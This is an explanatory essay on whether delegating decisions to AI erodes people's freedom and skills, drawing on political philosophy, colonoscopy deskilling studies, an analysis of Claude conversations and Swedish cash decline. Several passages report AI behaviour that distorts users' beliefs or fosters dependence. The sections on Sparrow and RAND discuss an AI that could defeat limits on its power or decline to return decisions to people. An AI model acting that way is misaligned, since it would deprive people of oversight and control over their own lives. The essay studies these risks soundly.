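No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but scored lowest on respecting unusual priorities, at 25.1 per cent. They averaged 59.5 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's models averaged 17.8 per cent. A typical reply to messages about such decisions expressed hesitation and then recommended what to do.

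Newer models scored higher on some measures and lower on others. Four of the most recent models scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored under 10. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent and its later Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24. The newest models tested date from 2025, and their developers have since released successors.

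The scores also depend on a debatable idea of what helps people. An experienced user might rather get a quick answer based on a sensible guess than a clarifying question. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they often disagreed with one another, and the marking model agreed with their average more closely than individual people did. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. Each test covers only one reply, so a model could pass them all and still make its user dependent over months of conversation.

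### Is friction paternalistic?

A traveller who knows what she wants may resent having to explain it. The designer has decided that she should reflect, and is using her time to make her do it.

This objection applies at least partly to Frischmann and Selinger. They describe a world of perfect happiness and say that majority support would not justify building it, because people's preferences depend on the technology they have grown up with. This may be true, but a designer could use the same argument to dismiss any wish for convenience.

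A better reply draws on a distinction that Frischmann and Benesch credit to the legal scholar Mark Lemley, between friction meant to prevent an activity and friction meant only to delay it so that people reflect. A pause before payment is of the second kind, and it is hard to object to if the traveller can turn it off. Someone still has to choose the initial setting, but the same is true of an assistant that pays without asking.

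The objection also doesn't apply to marking unconfirmed information or making it as easy to cancel as to book, since neither takes options away. Nor does it apply to practice trips if she asked for them, just as people pay for a gym they don't always feel like visiting. It does apply to compulsory practice and to a minimum prompt length that users can't bypass. The experiments strengthen the case against compulsion. Forcing works best for people who already like to think hard, and in the psychiatric study it failed particularly among those who don't. A compulsory version would take up everyone's time and might help least the people it was meant to protect.

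### Will competition remove it?

If users prefer the smoother product, a company that adds friction may lose them to one that doesn't. Frischmann and Benesch accept that market incentives mostly work against friction. Frischmann also argues, including in a post published by Stanford CIS, that consumers' choices are largely a product of habit. This casts doubt on whether those choices justify the smoother product's success, but it wouldn't help a company losing customers.

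Users may reject friction even when it would save them money. Suppose one in 20 bookings by the quick assistant contains a mistake that costs €60 to fix, an average of €3 per booking. If the redesigned assistant halves the number of mistakes, it saves €1.50 per booking but takes 110 seconds longer. The quick assistant would be the better deal only if the traveller valued her time at more than about €49 an hour. But she notices the delay on every trip, while mistakes are rare. With ten trips a year, she would meet one about every two years with the quick assistant and every four with the redesigned one, so she may never notice the improvement.

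Designs are most likely to survive competition when users can feel their benefits. Free cancellation is easy to advertise, and a good clarifying question saves people from repeating a search. The newer models' higher scores on clarifying questions suggest that developers can improve this without a law. But Claude's scores on social boundaries fell, and Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that developers may have incentives not to build models that maintain those boundaries.

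A pause before large payments could last if the law required every provider to include it, as the EU requires speed assistance in every new car. No company could then win customers by leaving it out, though users could still switch it off.

Practice trips are the hardest to keep. They take the most time and help only if the assistant fails or the traveller wants to stop using it, so few people would choose an assistant because it offered them. A law could require every company to include them, but most users would probably skip them if allowed. Forcing users to take them would be fully open to the objection about paternalism.

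## Is a loss agreed to step by step a loss of freedom?

Towns once had stables, farriers and water troughs, so a traveller could get almost anywhere on horseback. These mostly disappeared as people bought cars. Nobody voted on the change, and people who preferred horses lost a way of travelling, but hardly anyone would say that the car made them unfree. A libertarian can ask why replacing staffed counters or human drivers with AI systems should be any different, since the result wrongs nobody if every step was voluntary.

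This applies Nozick's principle, which still has defenders, to technology. *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers, 2017) defends his basketball example against the philosopher Gordon Barnes, who thinks it fails because Nozick neglected practical questions about justice.

But the principle is about justice, not freedom. A burglar imprisoned after a fair trial has suffered no wrong, yet he is clearly less free. A libertarian who concludes that nobody is less free because nobody was wronged has to say that only a violation of rights can reduce freedom, which implies that the burglar has lost none. It is more plausible to admit that people's options have shrunk but deny that they have a claim against anyone. That leaves open whether a community has reason to prevent the loss.

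### The neighbour who bought nothing

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, Cohen (1995) set out to refute Nozick's main argument against socialism. Cohen argues that Chamberlain's fortune affects even people who stayed at home. The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) explains that this point relies on the idea of an "effective share", meaning what someone can actually do with what she has.

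Suppose ten residents have €1,000 each and all hope to rent the only workshop in town. Eight of them pay the ninth €100 each for guitar lessons, which leaves him with €1,800. The tenth bought nothing and still has €1,000, but the ninth can now outbid her for the workshop. The rising fee at the staffed counter likewise worsened the options of the households that stayed.

Cohen counts people who are not yet born among the third parties. A child who grows up after the last counter has closed agreed to none of the steps. A libertarian can reply that everybody grows up in a world shaped by earlier people's choices, and that requiring the consent of the unborn would have prevented people from replacing the horse. But Cohen doesn't need to give the unborn a veto, because he says only that third parties may have "an interest against the contract", which a community can weigh against the interests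 of those who want to make it.

Even the fans, who never agreed to Chamberlain's fortune, might prefer to keep their society equal but see no point in boycotting the game alone. Cohen proposes a "democratically authorized taxation system" that keeps differences in wealth within acceptable limits, so that people can go to the game without endangering equality. The equivalent for delegation would be a vote to charge every household 3 a year for the counter and then let them all use the AI service as much as they liked.

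This won't persuade fans who care more about basketball than equality, or households that care more about convenience than having a fallback. If they are the majority, Cohen's case rests only on the interest of third parties, and voters may reasonably decide that this interest is too small to justify the expense.

### Living on someone's goodwill

One of Cohen's reasons for limiting wealth is that it can give its owner too much power over others. Defenders of non-domination, who call themselves republicans after the Roman republic, object mainly to unchecked power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She has latitude but not liberty, because she can speak only as long as her employer allows it.

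The worker gave her employer this power by choosing the job, but Pettit still objects because she has no protection against it. He favours welfare laws partly because people in need may otherwise sign contracts that put them at someone's mercy.

Pettit thinks such power is most serious when it is over a person's basic liberties, the choices that are important for living well in her society, such as communicating, moving home and entering into contracts. She has enough protection when she can look others in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere with her.

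In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about AI hope to build a superintelligence that cares about human interests. Sparrow argues that people would still be its slaves, since even a well-treated pet can run and play only if its owner allows it.

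Perhaps a friendly AI could carry out what people had decided among themselves, as a civil service does. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for this, but thinks people would remain free only if they could stop the AI when they disagreed with it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone wouldn't satisfy Sparrow either, because people would still depend on its wishes, and they would be free only if it could not act against them. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. If the AI's wishes could never change, many people would probably stop caring whether it was unable to harm them or just unwilling to.

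The argument applies only to a machine that nobody can check, which excludes a thermostat. Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere with someone now from the possibility that some agent will gain that power later. How much that possibility should worry people depends on how likely it is, but it doesn't make them unfree yet. So a household that delegates ten tasks to a system acquires a master only when it can no longer drop the system and has no protection against whoever controls it. The household may not notice when this happens, because on Pettit's account an agent can dominate people who are unaware of it.

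### Terms and conditions

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, give reasons to doubt that people agreed to each step, as both sides have so far assumed. They cite a study in which only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In 2014, six people accepted an offer of Wi-Fi from Europol on condition that they gave up their firstborn child "for the duration of eternity". A *Guardian* journalist who resolved to read the terms of every service he used got through 146,000 words in a week.

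The homework site Brainly can change its terms at any time without telling its users, so they have accepted terms that nobody has written yet. Rubel and colleagues think this agreement has done little harm, but that people's limited time and understanding undermine the legitimacy of some such agreements. They don't conclude that all of them are void.

A libertarian can accept this without giving up anything important, because Nozick's principle requires each step to be just. If a company hid a term or changed it later without notice, that step may not have been voluntary.

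Rubel and colleagues hold that freedom requires both non-domination and autonomy, a combination they call "ecological non-domination". Russian oligarchs are rich but lack non-domination, because their safety depends on the regime's favour, as the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky found when he spent nearly a decade in prison. Someone who grew up in an insular religious community may lack autonomy instead. She may have the money to leave and nobody to stop her, but may never have been able to imagine another life. If years of delegating to AI narrowed people's aims in a similar way, their agreement to the next step would be weaker evidence that they were free.

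The account allows some important decisions to be made with software. Rubel and colleagues think that American teachers rated by a program called EVAAS had a good complaint, because nobody could reproduce its results, nobody explained its method to them, and they could challenge it only in court. They are less sympathetic to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of a risk score, partly because he would probably have received the same sentence without it. That is an odd argument for anyone who cares about non-domination, because a slave with a kindly master may also live much as he would if he were free. Their other reasons are better. One is that most of the information behind the score was either fixed or under Loomis's control.

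### Who is the master?

The hundred households are a difficult case for republican theories of freedom. They lost their counter because of one another's choices, and none of them could have closed it at will. On Pettit's theory, only an agent that knows about its power can dominate others, so an unplanned process like this one cannot.

An AI system might itself be an agent. Pettit describes an agent as a system that reliably achieves its goals as circumstances change, guided by its representation of those circumstances. Some AI systems may already fit that description, although it is much harder to say whether they are aware of their power over people. But treating the AI service as an agent wouldn't help with the households, since it didn't close their counter either.

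Some republicans have therefore tried to explain domination without a single agent. Jaarte, in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, imagines Alice and Andy, who own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river. Waste from one plant is harmless, but waste from both would poison the fish that Bart lives on. Each owner independently offers not to dump waste if Bart pays $1,000 a month. Bart has to pay one of them, although neither alone could have forced him to. His situation would be the same if they had planned it. For Jaarte, Alice and Andy dominate Bart as a "diffuse collective", a group whose members behave alike without acting together.

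Jaarte accepts two limits on this idea. An unorganised group dominates someone only if its members' behaviour actually interferes with that person, whereas a single master dominates just by being able to interfere. The power also has to be one-sided, because otherwise everyone in a complex economy would dominate everyone else. The second limit excludes the hundred households, because they all had the same small effect on one another. Jaarte's theory applies better to a few large companies and their customers.

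According to *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), institutions can dominate people. On this view, slavery as an institution dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker. This at least identifies something legislators can change. But an institution has no will that anyone could be subject to, so it is unclear how much of the comparison with a master still holds.

*Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper about domination at work, keeps the requirement that domination involve an agent and treats social structures as causes of domination. Workers who own no land or machinery have to work for somebody, which puts each of them under a particular boss. The paper argues that anyone who objects to the boss's power already has a reason to object to the arrangements behind it. For delegation to AI, this means asking who gains power over people once an alternative has gone.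 If nobody does, republicans may have no grounds to object.

According to Pettit, when a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills useless, there may be nobody to blame, but they can still complain to the state if it could put things right and doesn't. The households could also make that complaint, though they would have to show that the counter was important enough to deserve public money.

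### Letters, emails and horses

Counting options is not enough to show that the counter was important. A town that loses its counter and gains forty booking apps has more options than before, but some residents may have lost the only one that suited them.

Pettit treats two ways of doing something as the same option if the differences between them don't matter to the person or by convention. For example, someone complaining to a newspaper can send a letter or an email, and usually won't care which. Pettit also thinks that basic liberties vary with technology and culture, so those of a Roman citizen were very different from ours. This explains why the horse is such a good example for libertarians, since the important liberty was being able to travel, and the car extended it.

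But the same test could hide a loss. For a woman who loves driving, taking an automated taxi to the shops is not equivalent to driving there. If nearly everyone regards the two as equivalent after twenty years, they will count as one option by convention, and the town will seem to have lost nothing.

People may also reasonably want less control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, argues that deferring to an AI system is a problem only when it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to make judgements that aren't really theirs. Someone who hates doing her taxes and hands them to software probably passes this test. Rubel and colleagues accept that other values can outweigh freedom, as in a public health emergency. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

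This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all delegation is a loss, but it is weaker when one person's preference removes another person's option. Someone could also want a system to do their taxes this year without wanting to give up the ability to go back to doing them personally.

### The last drivers in town

In a hypothetical town, the law requires all 10,000 drivers to have insurance for the harm they might do. Half are careful and cost the insurers €300 each a year in claims, while the other half cost €700. The insurers can't tell the two groups apart, so everyone pays €500 a year, ignoring overheads.

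Then automated cars arrive, and the careful drivers, who care most about safety, switch first. Once 4,000 of them have switched, the average claim for the remaining 6,000 drivers is about €633. A careful driver who still drives manually now pays more than twice what her own driving costs the insurer. More careful drivers switch, the premium climbs towards €700, and other drivers start to switch too. When only a few hundred manual drivers remain, the town's three insurers independently decide that policies for manual driving are no longer worth selling.

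Manual driving is still legal, but no one can get the insurance it requires. A retired teacher who loves driving and has never had a crash now travels by automated taxi. The rides are cheap and safe. One company provides all of them, and its terms allow it to close any account without giving a reason.

On Nozick's view, the drivers who switched, the insurers and the taxi company all acted within their rights. The law against driving uninsured stops the teacher from driving. A libertarian may support that law because it protects the people she might injure, but the law was not one of the voluntary steps. Cohen could point out that she still has her car and her savings but can do less with them, and that the town's children will never be able to drive there. The town should count those interests, though it may still decide that fewer crashes matter more.

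Under Pettit's theory, the insurers did not dominate her, because no single insurer could have kept her off the road. If they had formed a cartel, they might have dominated her. But if she needs the taxi company to see a doctor, buy food and visit friends, its power to close her account is a power over her basic liberties, even if it has never closed anyone's. Sparrow's argument about kind masters also applies to the company, and would apply to an AI system that ran the taxis if no one could overrule it.

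Under Jaarte's theory, one could object to the insurers as a group because they all refuse to sell the same kind of policy, and she can neither make them consider her interests nor do anything similar to them. But this would be domination only if it threatened a basic liberty, which it may not do while the taxis will take her anywhere. On Rubel and colleagues' account, she may have enough options to run her own life, but she is not fully free while the company can exclude her at will.

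| Account | Is the teacher less free? | Who or what is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Only because of the insurance requirement | The state |
| Cohen | She can do less with what she owns | Everyone who switched and the insurers, without having wronged her |
| Pettit and Sparrow | Yes, if she needs the taxis for her basic liberties | The taxi company |
| Jaarte | Only if she needs to drive for her basic liberties | The insurers as a group |
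| Rubel and colleagues | Yes, while the company can exclude her at will | The taxi company |

Suppose two more taxi companies arrive and the law requires all three to accept anyone who pays. Pettit's complaint mostly disappears, but the teacher still can't drive. Non-domination explains what is wrong with depending on one company, but not why losing the car itself might matter. Cohen's reply explains that, and so does an account of autonomy that counts driving among the teacher's own aims.

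### A loss both could accept

A libertarian and a republican could agree that the teacher has lost something when there is only one taxi company. The republican objects that the company she depends on owes her no explanation, while the libertarian can object that she depends on it partly because the state has closed off the alternative. If the company also changed its terms without notice after she had sold her car, both could say that she never agreed to the new terms.

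They might agree on a remedy. The town could let drivers guarantee compensation through their own fund instead of insurance. If 50 drivers put in €20,000 each, they would have €1 million. Even at €700 a driver, their claims would average only €35,000 a year. One very serious crash could still use up the whole fund, so the town might require a larger one. The libertarian would like this because it removes a legal barrier without making anyone else pay, and the republican would like it because the teacher could then do without the taxi company.

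Their agreement ends if too few drivers join. A libertarian would conclude that people didn't value driving enough to pay for it, and would want no further action. A republican would then want the law to stop the company from closing accounts without a good reason.

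## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to decide?

Suppose the town's drivers set up their compensation fund only after ten years of automated taxis. The retired teacher is now allowed to drive again, but she hasn't driven in a decade, so she has lost some of the skill and no longer trusts herself in heavy rain. The argument about gradual loss relies partly on people losing skills in this way, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

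### When taking a decision back stops making sense

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) predicts a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions. In this account, people hand over more choices as AI improves, starting with songs and films and moving on to partners, careers and votes. They then lose abilities they no longer use, such as critical thinking. Institutions come to prefer the machines' faster decisions and resist people who want to decide for themselves. Krook assumes that the AI acts in humanity's best interests, so making AI safe in that sense would not solve the problem.

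This prediction combines two changes, that AI systems come to decide better than people and that people lose skill by relying on them. Suppose a woman makes the right decision 80 times in 100 and an AI system does so 90 times. If she took her decisions back with her skill intact, she would make 10 fewer right decisions in every 100. If years of reliance had reduced her own score to 70, she would make 20 fewer, half because she had lost skill and half because the AI was better in the first place.

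Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under one, and her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule. But as Krook notes, she still toured the world and performed complicated shows. She had lost authority over her life but kept much of her skill, so her case illustrates domination better than deskilling.

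For evidence from earlier technologies, Krook cites Kunst's study of jobs and wages in more than 160 countries. It found that technological change since the 1950s had sharply reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing, which left workers with nowhere to learn craft skills. That was a loss for the workers, but mostly of skills that employers no longer wanted to pay for.

### Stars, spelling and polyps

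People can lose a skill without losing control of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Krook quotes a student who says "I cannot spell words anymore" and relies on autocorrect. Neither has become less able to decide where to go or what to write.

Losing the ability to judge what a system produces, or to refuse it and still cope, is more serious. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) lists the loss of competence to make decisions as a threat to agency, separate from threats to authenticity such as manipulation. Someone who has lost competence may know what she values but be unable to act on it, while someone who is being manipulated may act competently on values that aren't her own.

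The two kinds of skill are hard to separate when checking an answer takes the same ability as producing it. A driver can check a route by seeing whether she arrives, but a doctor checking whether an AI system has missed a growth in a patient's bowel has to be able to spot the growth herself. If she loses that skill, she also becomes a worse judge of the system. Some of the most direct evidence about deskilling comes from research on bowel examinations.

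### Six per cent or six percentage points?

In their chapter on human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which measured how often doctors performing colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

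The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the study's figures for 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4 per cent). The rate therefore fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about 21 per cent of the original rate. Budzyń's team correctly called this a "6% absolute decrease" in comments to GI & Hepatology News, carried by The Hospitalist. Without the word "absolute", the figure could be read as a relative fall of 6 per cent, which would have left the rate at 26.7 per cent.

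The drop in the detection rate is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI still predicted a lower rate in an analysis that adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

But a before-and-after comparison can't show why the rate fell. The season or differences between the patients may have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the change. Data from similar centres that had not adopted AI would have helped. If their detection rate had fallen from 28 to 26 per cent over the same months, AI could have accounted for only about four points of the six-point fall.

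Budzyń's team was surprised that the detection rate fell further in centres that had started with higher rates. Good doctors may have more skill to lose, or some centres may have had an unusually good three months before AI arrived and then returned to normal. The team concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in examinations without it.

### After the AI is switched off

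A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

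| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors found polyps more often with AI. After both groups stopped using it, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before using AI.

The less experienced group's final rate of 36.3 per cent mostly reflects who did the examinations, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven doctors, those who had started with the lowest rates, each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before, the group's overall rate would still have risen to about 36 per cent.

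Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the timing of the tests. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was looking for polyps. If the problem is a habit of looking around less, doctors might recover fairly quickly.

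The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a real fall of three points would fit both studies. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of 17 months after their first, and that extra practice could have hidden a loss. The studies also measured different things, since not every polyp is an adenoma.

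Every Norwegian doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and every Polish doctor had done more than 2,000. So neither study shows what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it. Those doctors matter most for Krook's prediction because they would have no earlier skill to recover.

Even a temporary loss of skill could make a hospital dependent on AI. Suppose AI helps doctors find adenomas in five more patients per hundred, but makes them miss six more per hundred when they work without it. A hospital that uses AI for 900 of every 1,000 patients finds adenomas in 45 more of those patients and in six fewer of the rest, a net gain of 39, so it would be right to keep the system. But if the system then fails and doctors have to examine all 1,000 patients without it, they will find adenomas in 60 fewer patients than they did before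 the hospital adopted AI.

### Effort, learning and checking

Evidence about thinking in general is weaker, because much of it comes from asking people about themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking lower. Using AI may have caused the lower ratings, but people who dislike mental effort may be more likely to use AI.

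Krook relies on Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Their work had also shifted towards checking information, fitting the AI's answers together and supervising the task. Krook concludes that abilities such as recalling facts and combining ideas decline as a result. But the survey asked about effort during tasks and did not test what people could still do alone. Someone who uses a calculator for her accounts puts less effort into arithmetic, whether or not she can still do it.

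Research on students has a similar problem. Krook cites a study in which students who handed more work to ChatGPT procrastinated more, reported memory loss and got lower marks. The study also found that students used ChatGPT more when they had heavy workloads and little time. An overloaded student might forget things and do badly in exams even without AI.

Test scores are better evidence than self-reports, but they need a fair comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they could not. It does not attribute the gap to AI, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. A better experiment would let a randomly chosen half of a class practise with AI and then give everyone the same test without it. If the AI group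 did better during practice but no better in the test, the tool would have improved their work without improving their skill. Lower test scores in the AI group would be evidence of harm.

Experiments on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output too much, come closer to testing whether people can refuse it. In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct the mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they liked AI. This suggests that people may fail to overrule a system even when they can, which is the problem that friction in design is meant to address. But this kind of experiment measures behaviour at one moment, so it can't show whether years of reliance make the tendency worse.

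Another experiment in the same chapter concerns authenticity. People who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own beliefs. They may have remained capable of writing and arguing, so a test of skill would not detect this effect.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to examine how people use AI outside experiments. Two of its authors worked at Anthropic. AI models screened the conversations and rated them on three ways they might distort someone's beliefs or choices. This let the researchers study the conversations without reading users' messages.

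| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

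These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next one. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

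Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Developers who train models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common among rated conversations. The paper does not identify the cause, since the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

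Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the rating model. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076 per cent is about 1,140. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. The researchers checked the model against human ratings and found that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. This supports the general pattern more than the exact rate of severe cases.

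The study may also have missed many cases, because people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so. Prunkl argues that observing behaviour isn't enough to establish manipulation and that researchers need to ask people whether they endorse their decisions on reflection, but nobody asked these users. A positive rating from a user who had thought the decision over a month later would be much better evidence that the choice was her own.

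The paper also states that it measures outcomes, not capacities. A man who sends his girlfriend messages written by Claude might still be able to write good ones himself. Finding out would require following the same people over time, but this study looked at separate conversations. It offers evidence that some people don't use their own judgement, but very little about whether they are losing the ability to.

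### What experts expect

Without long-term data, some researchers have asked experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own over several rounds. They asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers both handing key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Of the experts, 127 said they had expertise in this risk.

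The experts did not place this risk among the five most severe. They still estimated a 5 to 10 per cent chance that it would lead to a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce the dangers of AI. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion.

These numbers are judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as calibrated real-world frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The severity scale also fits this risk badly because it lists ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not lost skill or independence. An expert who expected millions of people to become worse at making decisions would have had to guess what that might lead to.

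The experts' comments describe different dangers. One worried that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off". Another expected more suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. Only the first comment is about being unable to take decisions back from AI, but both count towards the same rating.

### Counting who decides

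Groups can also lose the ability to decide, even if each member remains competent. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) is an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who built a mathematical model of this with his colleague Alvin Moon. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track how many humans and AI systems belong to the coalitions that can settle a question.

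A committee of five that decides by majority shows how humans can lose voting power without becoming any less clever. If all five members are human, 16 combinations of them can win a vote. If an AI system replaces one member, only five combinations of humans can win without its support. With two AI members, the three remaining humans can win on their own only if they all agree. With three, the two remaining humans need an AI's support to win, but the AIs have enough votes on their own.

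Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose control: AI could replace them in making a decision, in effect join the group that makes it, or decide which options people see, which he calls "agenda control". For example, if software picks three sites for a new school from a list of forty and five human councillors vote on them, any of the 16 possible majorities can still win, but none can choose a site the software left out. Neither counting votes nor testing the councillors' skill would reveal this loss.

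To notice such changes, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. As with loan reviewers, a low override rate may only mean that the system is accurate. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance. A drill without the system could also show whether staff still have the skill to replace it.

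Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations. But he sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, since he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

He gives three reasons why a loss of control might become irreversible. People might lack the skills to take decisions back, the AI systems in charge might not return them, and removing AI from every institution that relies on it might be too complex and expensive. Even if all the doctors in Norway and Poland kept their skills, the other two reasons would remain.

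## Can people still refuse, leave or go back?

People can keep every skill they need to go back to an older way of doing things and still be unable to, because somebody else has to supply the alternative. A Swede who has paid by card for ten years would need no practice to use cash again, unlike a doctor who has to relearn how to examine patients without AI. But many shops would refuse the cash, and paying a bill with it might mean travelling a long way.

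Libertarians say that people who dislike a service can leave it or pay a rival instead, while those who warn of a gradual loss of autonomy predict that people will become locked in. Sweden's move away from cash tests both claims. Cards and phone apps drove the change, mostly before today's AI existed, so it is evidence about how fallbacks disappear in general.

### Fifteen years of Swedish cash

In 2010, 40 per cent of Swedes had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop. The share was 10 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2025, according to the *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. In 2012 a group of banks launched Swish, an app that moves money between accounts within seconds. In 2025, 91 per cent of people had used it in the previous month.

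The services that supply cash shrank too. By 2016, 60 per cent of Swedish banks were entirely cashless, according to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Cash Deserts and Cash Swamps*. The bank-owned company Bankomat had about 2,200 cash machines in 2014 and fewer than 1,200 by July 2026 (Staunstrup 2026, *Ny lag att ta emot kontanter, men butiker nobbar redan sedlar*).

Paying a bill in person has become harder still. In January 2026 only 32 places in the country let people pay over the counter without being customers of a particular bank. That was 95 per cent fewer than in 2017, which implies there were about 640 then. Paying this way can cost up to 200 kronor (about €19) per bill.

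In the example of the hundred households, the fee rose because fewer people shared a fixed cost. The Riksbank's *Cost of payments in Sweden* (2023) describes the same effect with cash. Including everyone's time, the cost to society in 2021 was 13.4 kronor for a cash payment and 4.4 for a card or Swish payment. One reason is that the cost of depots, cash machines and security doesn't fall in proportion to cash use.

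Shoppers rarely paid a higher price because of this cost, though. Businesses, banks and other payment firms bore 70 per cent of it, and many of them stopped handling cash. When a shop refuses cash, even customers who would gladly pay a few kronor extra to use it cannot.

The Riksbank's surveys come close to measuring how often people try to opt out and fail. The *Payments Report 2024* (2024) found that half of respondents in 2023 had wanted to pay cash in a shop that wouldn't take it, up from 37 per cent in 2022. In 2025, about a third of those who had wanted to pay cash had been refused. That figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, which seem to be shares of all respondents. The surveys also count anyone who was refused even once, so they don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

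Even so, cash has outlasted the forecasts. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that about half of Swedish retailers expected to stop taking cash by 2025, and that two researchers thought shops might do so as early as 2023. One of them, Jonas Hedman, estimated that handling cash costs a shop more than it earns from cash sales once fewer than 7 per cent of transactions are in cash. The Marshall Society, a student economics society at Cambridge, says he expected the average shop to reach this point on 24 March 2023.

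Cash has since fallen below 7 per cent of purchases in the Riksbank's survey. Yet *Är kontantdöden nära?* (Zabielski, 2026) describes a trade survey of 300 shops in which 85 per cent still accepted cash in April 2026 and 78 per cent expected never to stop. Shops may keep accepting cash partly because they need it themselves. Cash and Swish are the back-ups that small businesses use most often when their internet connection fails.

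### Inside the cash bubble

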